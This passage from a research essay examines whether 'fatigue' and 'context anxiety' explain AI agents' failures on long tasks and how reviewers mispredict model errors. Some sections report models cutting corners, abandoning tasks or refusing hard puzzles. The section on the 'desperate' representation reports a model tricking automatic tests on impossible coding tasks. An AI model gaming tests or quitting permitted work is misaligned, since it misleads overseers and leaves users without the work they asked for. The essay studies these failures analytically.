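These results give reason to doubt that κ measures what happens to a worker during a task. Taken at face value, they show the opposite of fatigue, because an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. But they would also mean that people, who do get tired, are even less prone to fatigue than agents.

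### Mixing easy and hard tasks

A falling hazard rate can come entirely from differences between tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 long tasks. Half are hard, with a constant hazard rate of 0.5 per hour, and half are easy, with a constant rate of 0.05.

| Hours | Hard tasks still going | Easy tasks still going | Overall hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 303 | 476 | 0.225 |
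| 2 | 184 | 452 | 0.180 |
| 4 | 68 | 409 | 0.114 |
| 8 | 9 | 335 | 0.062 |

The overall hazard rate falls from 0.275 to about 0.11 in four hours, even though no individual task's rate falls. The hard tasks fail sooner, so most of the tasks still running are easy.

METR's data mixes tasks in a similar way, except that each task has only one length. Zhao proved that this makes the curve nearly useless for detecting a rising hazard rate. If task difficulty varies in the right way, a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 can come from tasks whose own κ is any value from 0.6 up, including 1 or 2, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help. When Zhao simulated tasks that differed in difficulty but each had a constant hazard rate, the fitted κ was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's estimates for leading models.

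Differences in difficulty can also make long work look more harmful than it is. Agents' longer attempts fail more often, partly because hard tasks take longer and are more likely to end in failure. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 attempts, in which the relationship between length and failure reversed once they controlled for difficulty.

### Running the same task twice

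Repeating a task gives information that a single attempt doesn't, because two attempts at the same task tend to have the same result if some tasks are much harder than others. Zhao showed that, under certain assumptions, we can calculate κ within a task from how often the attempts agree. The chance that two attempts both succeed on a task of length t equals the chance that one attempt succeeds on a task 2^(1/κ) times as long.

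In the example with 1,000 tasks, one attempt at a four-hour task succeeds 48 percent of the time. Two attempts both succeed 34 percent of the time, which is also the success rate of a single attempt at an eight-hour task. Eight hours is twice four, so κ is 1, and the calculation correctly finds a constant hazard rate behind the falling curve. If κ were 2, the matching single task would be 5.7 hours long.

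Zhao applied this to METR's data, focusing on models with a 50 percent horizon of at least 100 minutes. In the older of two data releases, all five such models had a κ above 1, with 95 percent intervals that excluded a constant hazard rate. In the newer release, the same was true of three of the five models on which Zhao could run the strictest version of the analysis. None of the main analyses showed a clearly falling hazard rate. However, when Zhao limited the newer release to tasks that METR had timed with real people, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared for all ten leading models.

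Even the positive results don't necessarily mean that agents get worse as they work. They depend on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder from the start, because they have more files or longer instructions, the estimated κ will be too high. Even if end-of-task results fit the assumption, it may still be false.

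### Records of individual steps

Zhao tested the prefix assumption on a task in which a model starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies it by one listed number and adds another. Each 24-step problem was also the first half of a 48-step problem. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version, but got the same 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 attempts at the long one.

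The assumption therefore failed. The main cause was the longer lists in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens. Asking for more steps made little difference. A second model, GPT-OSS-20B, got the first 48 steps right 31 percentage points less often when the problem continued to 96 steps. The longer lists accounted for about half of that drop.

Step-by-step records can also show a rising hazard rate directly. If an attempt has a 70 percent chance of getting through the first 24 steps, and the second half is no riskier, its chance of getting through all 48 should be at least 49 percent (0.7²). Qwen3-8B fell about 50 percentage points short of a minimum calculated this way, so at least some problems became much riskier in the second half.

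Fatigue would produce this pattern, but the model's error rate returned to about the level of a short problem when Zhao gave it steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct intermediate number. The new problem had shorter lists and none of the model's earlier reasoning, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. In either case, the model recovered because its input text was different.

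*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026) also reports a rising hazard rate. Mittal analysed 10,664 attempts by nine models, mostly small or old, at tasks such as keeping account balances, editing strings and following a hidden chain of links with a tool. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 were among the stronger models. Average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long attempts to 44 percent in the last third.

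A hazard rate is the chance of failing at a given step among attempts that haven't failed yet. Mittal's average accuracy seems to include steps after the first error, and the paper reports that agents rarely recovered from an error. Accuracy would then fall even at a constant hazard rate. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of a first error at every step and gets everything wrong afterwards. Over 30 steps, its average accuracy falls from 90 percent in the first third to 60 percent in the last. To show an accelerating hazard, Mittal would have to compare only attempts that were still correct at the start of each step.

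The study's other results are mixed. A constant chance of success per step fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. On the chain of links, though, DeepSeek-V3 solved every problem with two or four links, 67 percent with eight and 27 percent with sixteen. Its success fell faster than it would with a constant chance per step, but the percentages suggest only about fifteen attempts per length, and one small model did better with sixteen links than with four.

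Mittal also projects success rates for longer tasks, from 42 percent at 8 steps to 30 percent at 30 steps and 24 percent at 100. These figures can't come from the paper's average reliability of 0.61 per step, since 0.61⁸ is only 2 percent. They would make sense if Mittal calculated a projection for each model and task and then averaged them. They would then be another example of mixing, because the implied hazard rate falls from about 2 percent per step between 8 and 15 steps to 0.3 percent between 30 and 100, although each projection assumes a constant rate.

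The two step-level studies therefore differ in what they can show. Zhao gave the same steps to the same model in a short and a long problem and counted an attempt as failed from its first error. Mittal covered more models and included a task with tool use, but pooled the results and averaged over steps both before and after an error.

Mittal also shortened the context, giving models the current state and only their recent turns. Each doubling of the number of steps then cut the odds of success by 50 percent, compared with 36 percent when models kept their full history. Mittal suggests that the shortened context left out earlier reasoning the models still needed. Sinha and colleagues had found that shortening the context helped, but their task was to keep a running total, which didn't depend on older turns.

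### Errors that surface late

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 1,794 attempts by coding agents in which failures tended to start early but become visible only later. An agent that misunderstands a requirement in its first few steps may not fail a test until it has written most of the program.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* presents a simple model of how agents fail during long tasks. At each step, an agent with no errors has a 3 percent chance of making one, and an agent with an uncorrected error has a 5 percent chance of failing for good. If the agent cannot recover from errors, about 5 percent of attempts are free of errors after 100 steps. If it has a 25 percent chance per step of finding and repairing an error, the share is about 60 percent.

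In the same model, the hazard rate (the chance per step that an attempt still going will finally fail) can rise even though the agent is no more likely to make a new error at the end than at the beginning. If the agent never recovers from errors, the rate is zero at the first step, since no attempt contains an error yet. It rises to about 1 percent after 10 steps and 3 percent after 100, because more of the remaining attempts contain a hidden error.

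One error may also make the next more likely. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a coding agent based on GPT-4 eventually succeeded with 90.5 percent of its edits, but only 57.2 percent after a failed edit. Self-conditioning could explain the drop, but edits that fail on the first try are probably also harder.

### Context anxiety

Some agents start to hurry or give up when they seem to be running out of room in their context window, a behaviour engineers call "context anxiety". *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, noticed this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the model approached the limit, it summarised its progress and made quicker decisions. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of room, because it gave very precise estimates of how many tokens remained that were consistently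 too low.

Cognition stopped this behavior by enabling a context window of a million tokens but capping use at 200,000. The model then behaved as if it had plenty of room. This was an observation by engineers, not a controlled experiment, but it is informative because the change didn't give the model rest or make the work easier.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues studied context anxiety more systematically in *Lost in Context* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). They gave six models Towers of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks. The 12-disk puzzle takes 4,095 moves, but all the solutions fitted within the models' output limits. Other models then checked the reasoning for statements that the task was too long or exceeded the solving model's capacity.

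The researchers attributed 73 percent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66 percent of DeepSeek R1's to context anxiety. The figure was only 11 percent for Sonnet 4.5, the model that popularized the term, and 5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Context anxiety generally became more common as the puzzles got bigger, and Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 refused nearly all of the hardest ones.

When a model expressed such worries, its accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than in its other attempts at puzzles of the same size, and its correct answers were about 54 percent longer. Models that expressed worries overestimated the tokens they needed by 24 percent on average, while the others underestimated by 19 percent. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimating the work causes models to give up. But they asked for the estimates only after each attempt, so difficulty with the puzzle might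 have caused the worries, the high estimate and the wrong answer.

Their training experiment is better evidence that the behaviour can change. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on correct solutions that contained no such worries, using only puzzles with an even number of disks. The rate of context anxiety on seven-disk puzzles fell from 0.63 to 0.34. The model solved 83 percent of five-disk puzzles, up from 77 percent, a difference of only two puzzles out of 30. Training on all correct solutions, including those with worries, lowered its score to 47 percent.

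### The "desperate" representation

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that Sonnet 4.5 also has patterns of internal activity that represent emotion concepts, including one for "desperate".

The Decoder describes an experiment in which the researchers gave the model programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly but could appear to complete by tricking the automatic tests. One task was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. As the model's attempts failed, the "desperate" pattern became steadily more active. The Decoder reports that desperation pushed the model toward shortcuts.

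In this example the activity rose after failures, which is different from rising with the amount of work. A person who has spent an afternoon on an impossible task might also cheat and blame tiredness. To connect the activity with fatigue, though, researchers would have to compare long runs that go well with equally long runs that go badly.

Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests why such patterns might exist. Developers train models to act like a character with human traits, so models may develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology. This would explain why the behaviour looks familiar, even if its cause is not the same as in people. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, considers it debatable whether these findings can teach us anything about emotions in biological brains.

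### Tiredness, a deadline or a learned stopping rule

Context anxiety isn't much like tiredness. People get tired only after working or being awake for a long time, whereas some models gave up on large puzzles without seriously trying. Cognition's fix also worked by changing how much room the model appeared to have in its context window.

A deadline is a better comparison. Someone who thinks an exam ends in five minutes will skip steps, then slow down on learning that there is another hour. Sonnet 4.5 reacted similarly to the larger context window. But the comparison is incomplete, because Anthropic found that summarising the earlier conversation to free up space didn't eliminate Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety. Its engineers had to clear the context completely and start a new agent with written notes about the state of the work. If the model had been reacting only to the space it had left,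 the summary should have been enough. Perhaps other signs of a long job, which a summary preserves, also led it to finish early.

The behaviour may come from a stopping rule that models learn in training. Developers sometimes penalise a model for overly long answers, and a model can reduce the penalty by finishing early whenever a task looks long. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, suggest this explanation for Kimi K3, whose developers used such penalties. Nobody has tested it by training otherwise identical models with and without the penalty. The explanation is also compatible with the deadline comparison, since a learned rule could depend on how much room the model appears to have.

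Newer models still show related behaviour, though not always the same kind. Devoto and colleagues let four models from 2026 decide when to replace parts of their history with a summary. When told to consider this only once the context was 85 percent full, most waited until about then. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 typically made its first summary when a 128,000-token context was 29 percent full, and Claude Opus 5.5 when it was 16 percent full. DeepSeek V4 Pro started at 40 percent of a 256,000-token context. The instruction had less effect on GPT-6.1 Sol.

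Devoto and colleagues call this context anxiety too, but summarizing early is much less drastic than abandoning a task. In larger contexts, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 percentage points lower without the timing instruction than when the software handled the summaries. GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss.

Opus 5.5 came closer to the original behaviour in another test. When the models received a warning that a 64,000-token context was nearly full, Opus usually acknowledged it and gave its final answer, while the others usually summarised their work and carried on. The limit was real this time, so hurrying was more reasonable than it had been for Sonnet 4.5. But Opus could have made room and continued, and in the smaller contexts it scored worse than when the software summarised automatically.

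A workaround for one model may be unnecessary for the next. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites the context resets for Sonnet 4.5 as an example of an assumption that can become outdated as models improve. Cognition, which first reported the problem, now trusts Claude Fable 5 to work through the night, according to Anthropic's promotional interview *Working at the frontier*.

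## How people predict where a model will err

People who check a model's work guess where it will go wrong by comparing it to a person, since most of what they know about errors comes from other people. Engineers have written about "context anxiety" in models, for example, using a word they might have used for a colleague. This habit may make models' errors look more like people's than they are. Someone who expects errors only on hard questions will check only those, find a few, and miss the errors on easy ones.

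### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a model's answer to one question to judge how likely it is to get another right. They call this the human generalization function. For example, someone who has seen a model solve a college physics problem will probably trust it with school arithmetic, but won't have learned anything about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

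In the survey, people first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw an answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, which covered academic and professional subjects as well as puzzles designed to be hard for models. People didn't change their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers increasingly used pairs for which a program predicted a change. They collected 18,972 judgements.

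These judgements were regular enough that a version of BERT trained on the survey could predict which pairs would change people's minds. It scored 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.60 for predictions based only on whether the first answer was right. Its predictions suggest that people revise their expectations more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. For example, people start to doubt a language model's chemistry if it gets an easy question about colours wrong, but a correct answer doesn't raise their expectations.

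This is a sensible way to judge a person, but it can fail with a model. Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, worked out an economic quantity but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It kept track of players who swapped positions in a football match, then failed on a nearly identical problem. In both cases, people who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second problem right. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises the study as showing that people make such predictions well about other people but poorly about language models.

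### Why a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example in which a more capable model makes more errors in use. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. After a short trial, a user gives A only arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The user sees B solve a multivariable calculus problem and trusts it with all three subjects. If these are equally common, B gets a third of its questions wrong, even though it is at least as good as A at each subject.

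To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers combined the answers of eight models with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would have. If b is the believed chance that an answer is right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for each question is

y · b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The weight α sets how much errors matter. A weight of 1 suits someone who would use a model whenever it seems more likely than not to be right, and a weight of 99 suits someone who needs to be 99 percent sure. The researchers divided each model's total by the highest score possible for that model. With a weight of 1, GPT-4 came first with 0.569, and Alpaca, a small early model, came last with 0.466. With a weight of 99, the order reversed, with Alpaca at 0.392 and GPT-4 at 0.379.

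This reversal is weaker than it sounds. Because the weight is so large, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted, on average, the answers that turned out wrong. By these figures, people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers roughly a 62 percent chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61 percent. Someone who needed to be 99 percent sure would seldom have used either model. Dividing by the highest possible score also removes most of GPT-4's advantage from making fewer errors. So the result suggests that GPT-4's errors were no easier to predict than a much weaker model's, but not that more of them would have reached users.

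Direct replications with models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. People have also had more practice with language models since the survey, and Vafa and colleagues expected that this might change how people generalize.

### Human difficulty as a guide

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested more directly whether people expect questions that are hard for people to be hard for a model too. They used 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 percent of them, while adults recruited online solved 67 percent. ChatGPT failed on around a fifth of the problems that people found easy and around a fifth of those they found hard.

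Participants expected ChatGPT, like people, to do worse on problems that more people failed. For each extra ten percentage points of people who failed a problem, they lowered their estimate of another person's chance of solving it by 6.5 points and of ChatGPT's chance by 3.2 points. They seem to have known that ChatGPT wasn't quite like a person, but still expected a problem's difficulty for people to affect it about half as much. They also lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

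Expectations like these are sometimes right. The older models that Zhou and colleagues tested made more errors on questions that were harder for people. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments, and people's difficulty ratings matched the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* also found that people's answers to individual stories helped predict which stories models would get right. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that we badly misjudge how a model's behaviour carries over between tasks, because models lack some of the abilities behind human performance. That seems too strong for questions within one field, where difficulty for people is often a reasonable first guess at difficulty for models.

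Generalizing across fields is riskier. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after they have seen evidence against it. This assumption misled the user of model B. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the theoretical point that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is reliable.

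### Human-like errors and human-like presentation

People also draw different conclusions from different kinds of error. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some useless answers from a parenting advice chatbot. Half saw errors that a reasonable person might make, and the other half saw stranger ones. In the researchers' example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat doesn't help, but it is a more understandable error than advice on baby food.

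A chatbot's strange errors reduced parents' trust by 75 percent more than its less strange errors did, although other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless. Afterwards, 39 percent of the parents who had seen strange errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the others. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so a strange error wasn't good evidence that it was a bad chatbot.

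Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found a much weaker effect. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams from written descriptions. The researchers had planted one, three or five errors in either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

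The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were in simple diagrams and 25 cents when they were in complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But errors in simple diagrams lowered people's ratings of how useful AI is to them, so these errors may have affected opinions more than willingness to pay.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept errors a human wouldn't make if they can tell where those errors occur. Everyone knows what a calculator can do, for example, even though it is nothing like a person. The errors in their experiment followed a simple pattern, whereas nobody could easily tell which parenting questions the chatbot would misunderstand. They didn't test a less obvious pattern, so this explanation is still a guess.

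Making an AI seem human can also affect how people use it. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 participants repeatedly chose whether a person or an AI should attempt a mathematics problem, and saw whether each attempt succeeded. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems.

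For half the participants, the AI had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. For the rest, the researchers called it a "black box" and avoided human terms. After 60 choices, 34 percent of the first group (about 20 people) gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15 percent of the second (about 9). The experiment measured which solver people chose, not where they expected errors, so the human-like version may have just seemed more capable. It is still unclear whether human-like wording makes people more likely to expect a model to err where humans do.

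A model's explanations can make people more confident in their predictions of its answers without making those predictions much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent.

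### Length, formality and references

A careless person's work often looks careless. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* points out that fluent language usually goes with familiarity and competence in everyday life, so people reasonably treat it as a sign of accuracy. They do so even when an experimenter has made a statement artificially easy to process. Fluency is a much less useful sign of accuracy in a language model, because the model's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones.

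Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied how people judge such answers. Three evaluators rated answers from four chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, in three rounds with different questions. They tended to give higher ratings to longer, more formally structured answers with more references, even when the references were irrelevant or didn't work. One evaluator criticised a clear and complete answer for being too brief. The evaluators also mixed up the criteria, for example by marking an answer down for correctness when they wanted more depth.

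Some questions in the last round were about things that don't exist. When asked what had changed in a UNESCO charter on AI education, Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway, based on other documents. None of the evaluators objected, but they may have found the extra information helpful, so it isn't clear that they missed an error.

All three evaluators belonged to the research team. The study also didn't compare long and short versions of the same answer, so it can't show how much length alone raised the ratings. Oliveira and colleagues cite an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) in which people trusted longer answers more, even when those answers were less accurate.

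### Teaching people where models fail

Telling people where a model tends to fail might help if their expectations are wrong. An earlier study tried this with GPT-3.5 and found that the lesson didn't make people more accurate when they answered questions with the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tried to find out why.

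They first checked whether there was anything to teach. A useful pattern has to account for a good share of the model's errors, which they call coverage, and the model has to fail often on questions that fit it:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / right answers in the group

They grouped questions by topic and looked for groups where the model got at least one question in three wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5).

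| Model and questions | Topics above the threshold | Share of all errors they cover |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, mathematics | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, health | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, school mathematics by skill | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, school mathematics by skill | 1 | 11.2% |

Describable patterns do exist, but the only lesson from the first row is not to use the model for mathematics. In the last row, 89 percent of GPT-4o's errors on these problems were in topics where it was usually right, so someone who learned the pattern perfectly would still miss them. Grouping the questions differently might reveal better patterns, but lists of weak topics probably become less useful as models improve.

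Stringham and colleagues then tested four automatic methods for finding these known patterns. The simplest was to give GPT-4o the questions a model had got wrong and ask what they had in common. Another model rated how well the descriptions matched the real topics on a scale from 1 to 5. A description rated 4 was usually good enough for teaching, while one rated 3 often left out something important. The simple method scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the questions. The earlier study's method, which first sorts questions into clusters, never scored above 3.3. Poor descriptions could therefore explain part of the earlier failure.

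Another possible reason is that the earlier study measured the wrong thing. A person may learn that a model is bad at statistics but still use its answer, because they can't do statistics either. Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 people whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, both before and after a lesson on its strengths and weaknesses. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 people were better at predicting the model's failures.

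The average combines very different results across subject areas. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60 to 92 percent in elementary mathematics but fell from 50 to 8 percent in machine learning and from 64 to 12 percent in moral scenarios. The researchers think people applied descriptions to questions they didn't really fit, as the teachers in BUGGY did when they chose a rule that was too specific.

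The study apparently had no control group, and people answered the same questions twice, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Accuracy also rose from 0 to 63 percent on questions that matched none of the failure patterns in the lesson, so people may have changed how much they trusted the model in general, as well as learning its particular weaknesses.

### The words researchers use

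Researchers also use what they know about people to make sense of models. *Position* (2024), a paper on exaggerated claims about AI, notes that we can always draw on our own experience to explain unfamiliar behaviour. It cites a 1944 experiment in which people saw human-like stories even in random movements of simple shapes.

Words borrowed from psychology often imply a cause for a model's errors. "Fatigue" suggests that work has worn the model down and that rest would help. "Anxiety" suggests an inner state that makes it hurry, and "slip" suggests that it was trying to do the right thing. Usually the researcher has seen only a wrong answer or a decline in performance over time, either of which could have several causes.

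Researchers can derive categories from the errors themselves instead of borrowing them. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) did this for about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 sets of questions. For each wrong answer, a language model received the question, any reference answer and up to three correct answers by other models. It listed what a correct answer needed, found the first major error and gave it a short label. The model then grouped the labels into broader categories, revised these in several rounds and assigned every error to one of them.

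The result, ErrorAtlas, has 17 categories. The most common are leaving out a required element (16 percent of errors), misinterpreting the task (12 percent) and faulty logic (9 percent). The labels also show that a test's purpose is a poor guide to why a model failed it. On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, about 44 percent of the errors were ones that had little to do with reasoning, such as miscounting, miscalculating or leaving something out.

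However, even these categories can imply a cause. When asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained what the drug is for, but didn't list the inactive ingredients. The labelling model classified this as an omission. It could equally be a misinterpretation, if GPT-4o interpreted the question as asking what sort of drug Tasmar is. In a person, the omission would be a lapse and the misinterpretation a mistake, and the answer alone doesn't show which it was.

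The labels also depend on how the researchers ask for them. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the instructions and checked 100 cases by hand, 25 of the new labels were for a different error. A second language model accepted about 91 percent of the original analyses, but two models can share a bias, and the researchers call the approach "somewhat circular". When a different model labelled a smaller sample, only about half of the original categories reappeared, though these included most of the common ones.

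### Testing whether a label is useful

A human label is arguably useful if it predicts new errors, whatever happens inside the model. By this standard, "capture error" is fairly useful for the altered riddles, which models failed more often when they could recite the original. "Fatigue" is less useful, since Sinha and colleagues could cause part of the decline just by planting errors in the context.

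A direct test could compare how well people predict a model's errors with and without the label. Three groups would see the same twenty errors by a model. The first group would get no other information, the second would get the term "capture error" and its definition, and the third would get a plain description, such as "gives the usual answer to a familiar question even though a detail has changed". Everyone would then estimate how likely the model is to fail on each of a set of new questions, and say which wrong answer they expect.

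The researchers can score each estimate p as (p − e)², where e is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't, and average the scores over the questions. Lower averages are better. If a model fails on 20 percent of the questions, a person who always says 20 percent scores 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. The label is useful only if people who see it score below 0.16 and below the group that saw only the errors. If the plain description lowers scores just as much, the psychological term adds nothing to it.

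The same approach would work for ErrorAtlas. Researchers could use a model's mix of error categories on half of the datasets to predict its errors on the other half, and check whether those predictions are better than ones based on its accuracy alone.

The new questions should include cases where the human explanation and the plain one lead to different predictions. Participants should also predict what happens if the model gets an hour's pause with the same text in its context, or an unrelated task in a new conversation. The word "fatigue" is most likely to mislead them in these cases.

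## What this means for checking model output

Checking work thoroughly can take as long as doing it, so most reviewers check only part of it, which they choose based on their experience with people. They look hardest at the difficult parts and skim the routine ones. They check less carefully when someone has a good record, and more carefully towards the end of a long job. They believe colleagues who sound sure, and ask somebody else when in doubt. When the author is a model, some of these habits need only a small change, but others lead the reviewer to check the wrong parts.

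### Checking the hard parts and skimming the rest

It makes sense to check the hard parts of a person's work and skim the rest. Novices make mistakes where they lack knowledge, and practised people do routine work reliably, apart from slips they often notice themselves. To see how much this matters, suppose a novice and a model each produce 1,000 outputs, of which 200 look hard. A reviewer has time to check 200 and catches every error in the ones she checks.

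| | Novice | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the 200 hard outputs | 15% | 5% |
| Error rate on the 800 easy outputs | 1% | 3.5% |
| Errors in hard and easy outputs | 30 and 8 | 10 and 28 |
| Errors found by checking the hard outputs | 30 of 38 | 10 of 38 |
| Errors found by checking 200 at random, on average | 7.6 of 38 | 7.6 of 38 |

With the model, the rule is little better than picking outputs at random. The reviewer also finds only a third as many errors in the model's work as in the novice's, so she may conclude that the model is three times as reliable, although each made 38 errors.

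Field data on software suggest that equal totals are realistic. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), accepted pull requests (proposed changes to a program) written by agents were slightly less likely than people's to contain a change that later caused a bug. In company data from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), developers opened a bug fix within a week of an AI-labelled pull request 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests. But they also opened pull requests for new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. Both studies looked at changes that had passed review, so they can't show how many errors the reviewers had removed.

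The model's error rates in the example are only an illustration, and for some work the novice's column may be closer to a model's real rates. In *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models extract eight pieces of information about each of 60 exam questions. When the models completed the task, they were always right about a question's type and score, but right only 88 percent of the time about the knowledge it tested, which was the most open-ended item. Most people would have guessed that, but fewer would guess that leading models solve logic problems more reliably than they count objects in a picture.

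Since a reviewer rarely knows which column of the table describes her case, she should spend some of her checks on a random sample of the easy outputs. If she moves 100 of her 200 checks there, she finds on average 1.5 fewer of the model's errors, but 14 fewer of the novice's. The better her sense of difficulty predicts errors, the more of them she misses by sampling. In the model's case, she has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one error among the 100 easy outputs and will find 3.5 on average. She can use that result to make a rough estimate of how many errors remain in the outputs nobody checked.

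Simple-looking work is worth including in the sample. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 pieces of code written by people and by three models that are now old. The models' code was simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more high-risk security flaws, unused parts and leftover debugging code. A reviewer who judged risk by how complicated the code looked would have checked the people's code more closely.

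### Trusting a good record

A colleague who has handled fifty invoices correctly will probably handle the next one correctly, and if she makes a mistake, explaining it once may be enough to prevent another like it. A model's record is a less reliable guide to its next result, because a small change to the task, a new version or a different reasoning setting can change where it fails.

A short record of correct output can be enough to make people trust a system too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from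 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

Ten correct suggestions in a row are weak evidence that a model is reliable, because a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time will get ten in a row right about 35 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3.5 percent, a reviewer would need about 85 correct outputs in a row, drawn from a fair sample of the work she plans to stop checking. It therefore helps to record how many outputs of each kind someone has checked, and to restart the count when the model or its settings change.

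### Looking harder late in a long job

Tired people make more errors near the end of a task, so it makes sense to check the end of their work closely. Agents can also do worse late in a task, but many of their failures start early. A reviewer who waits for the last pages may find the effects of an error that she could have corrected before most of the work was done.

Someone supervising an agent should check how it has interpreted the task before it gets far, then check intermediate results that later steps depend on. If each part of the job starts in a fresh context, the notes passed to the next part are also worth checking, because they are short and all the later work relies on them.

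The reviewer is now the person most likely to get tired. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* reports that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average, and that even experienced ones miss up to 10 percent of subtle but clinically important errors. Looking for a few errors in hundreds of good outputs is also like watching Mackworth's clock for a double jump. Short sessions would help, as would varying the order of the parts so that the same one isn't always last.

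### Treating confidence as knowledge

People often know when they are out of their depth, and being confidently wrong can be embarrassing, so a colleague's certainty is some evidence that they are right. A model's confident tone is much weaker evidence, because its wrong answers often show no sign of doubt. A hedge may be a good reason to check an answer, but the lack of one justifies skipping the check only if the model's unhedged answers have been right more often than its hedged ones. It is more useful to ask the model for something the reviewer can verify, such as the page a figure came from or a calculation she can repeat.

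Reviewers can also be too confident in their own checks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual log of steps and summaries, people missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

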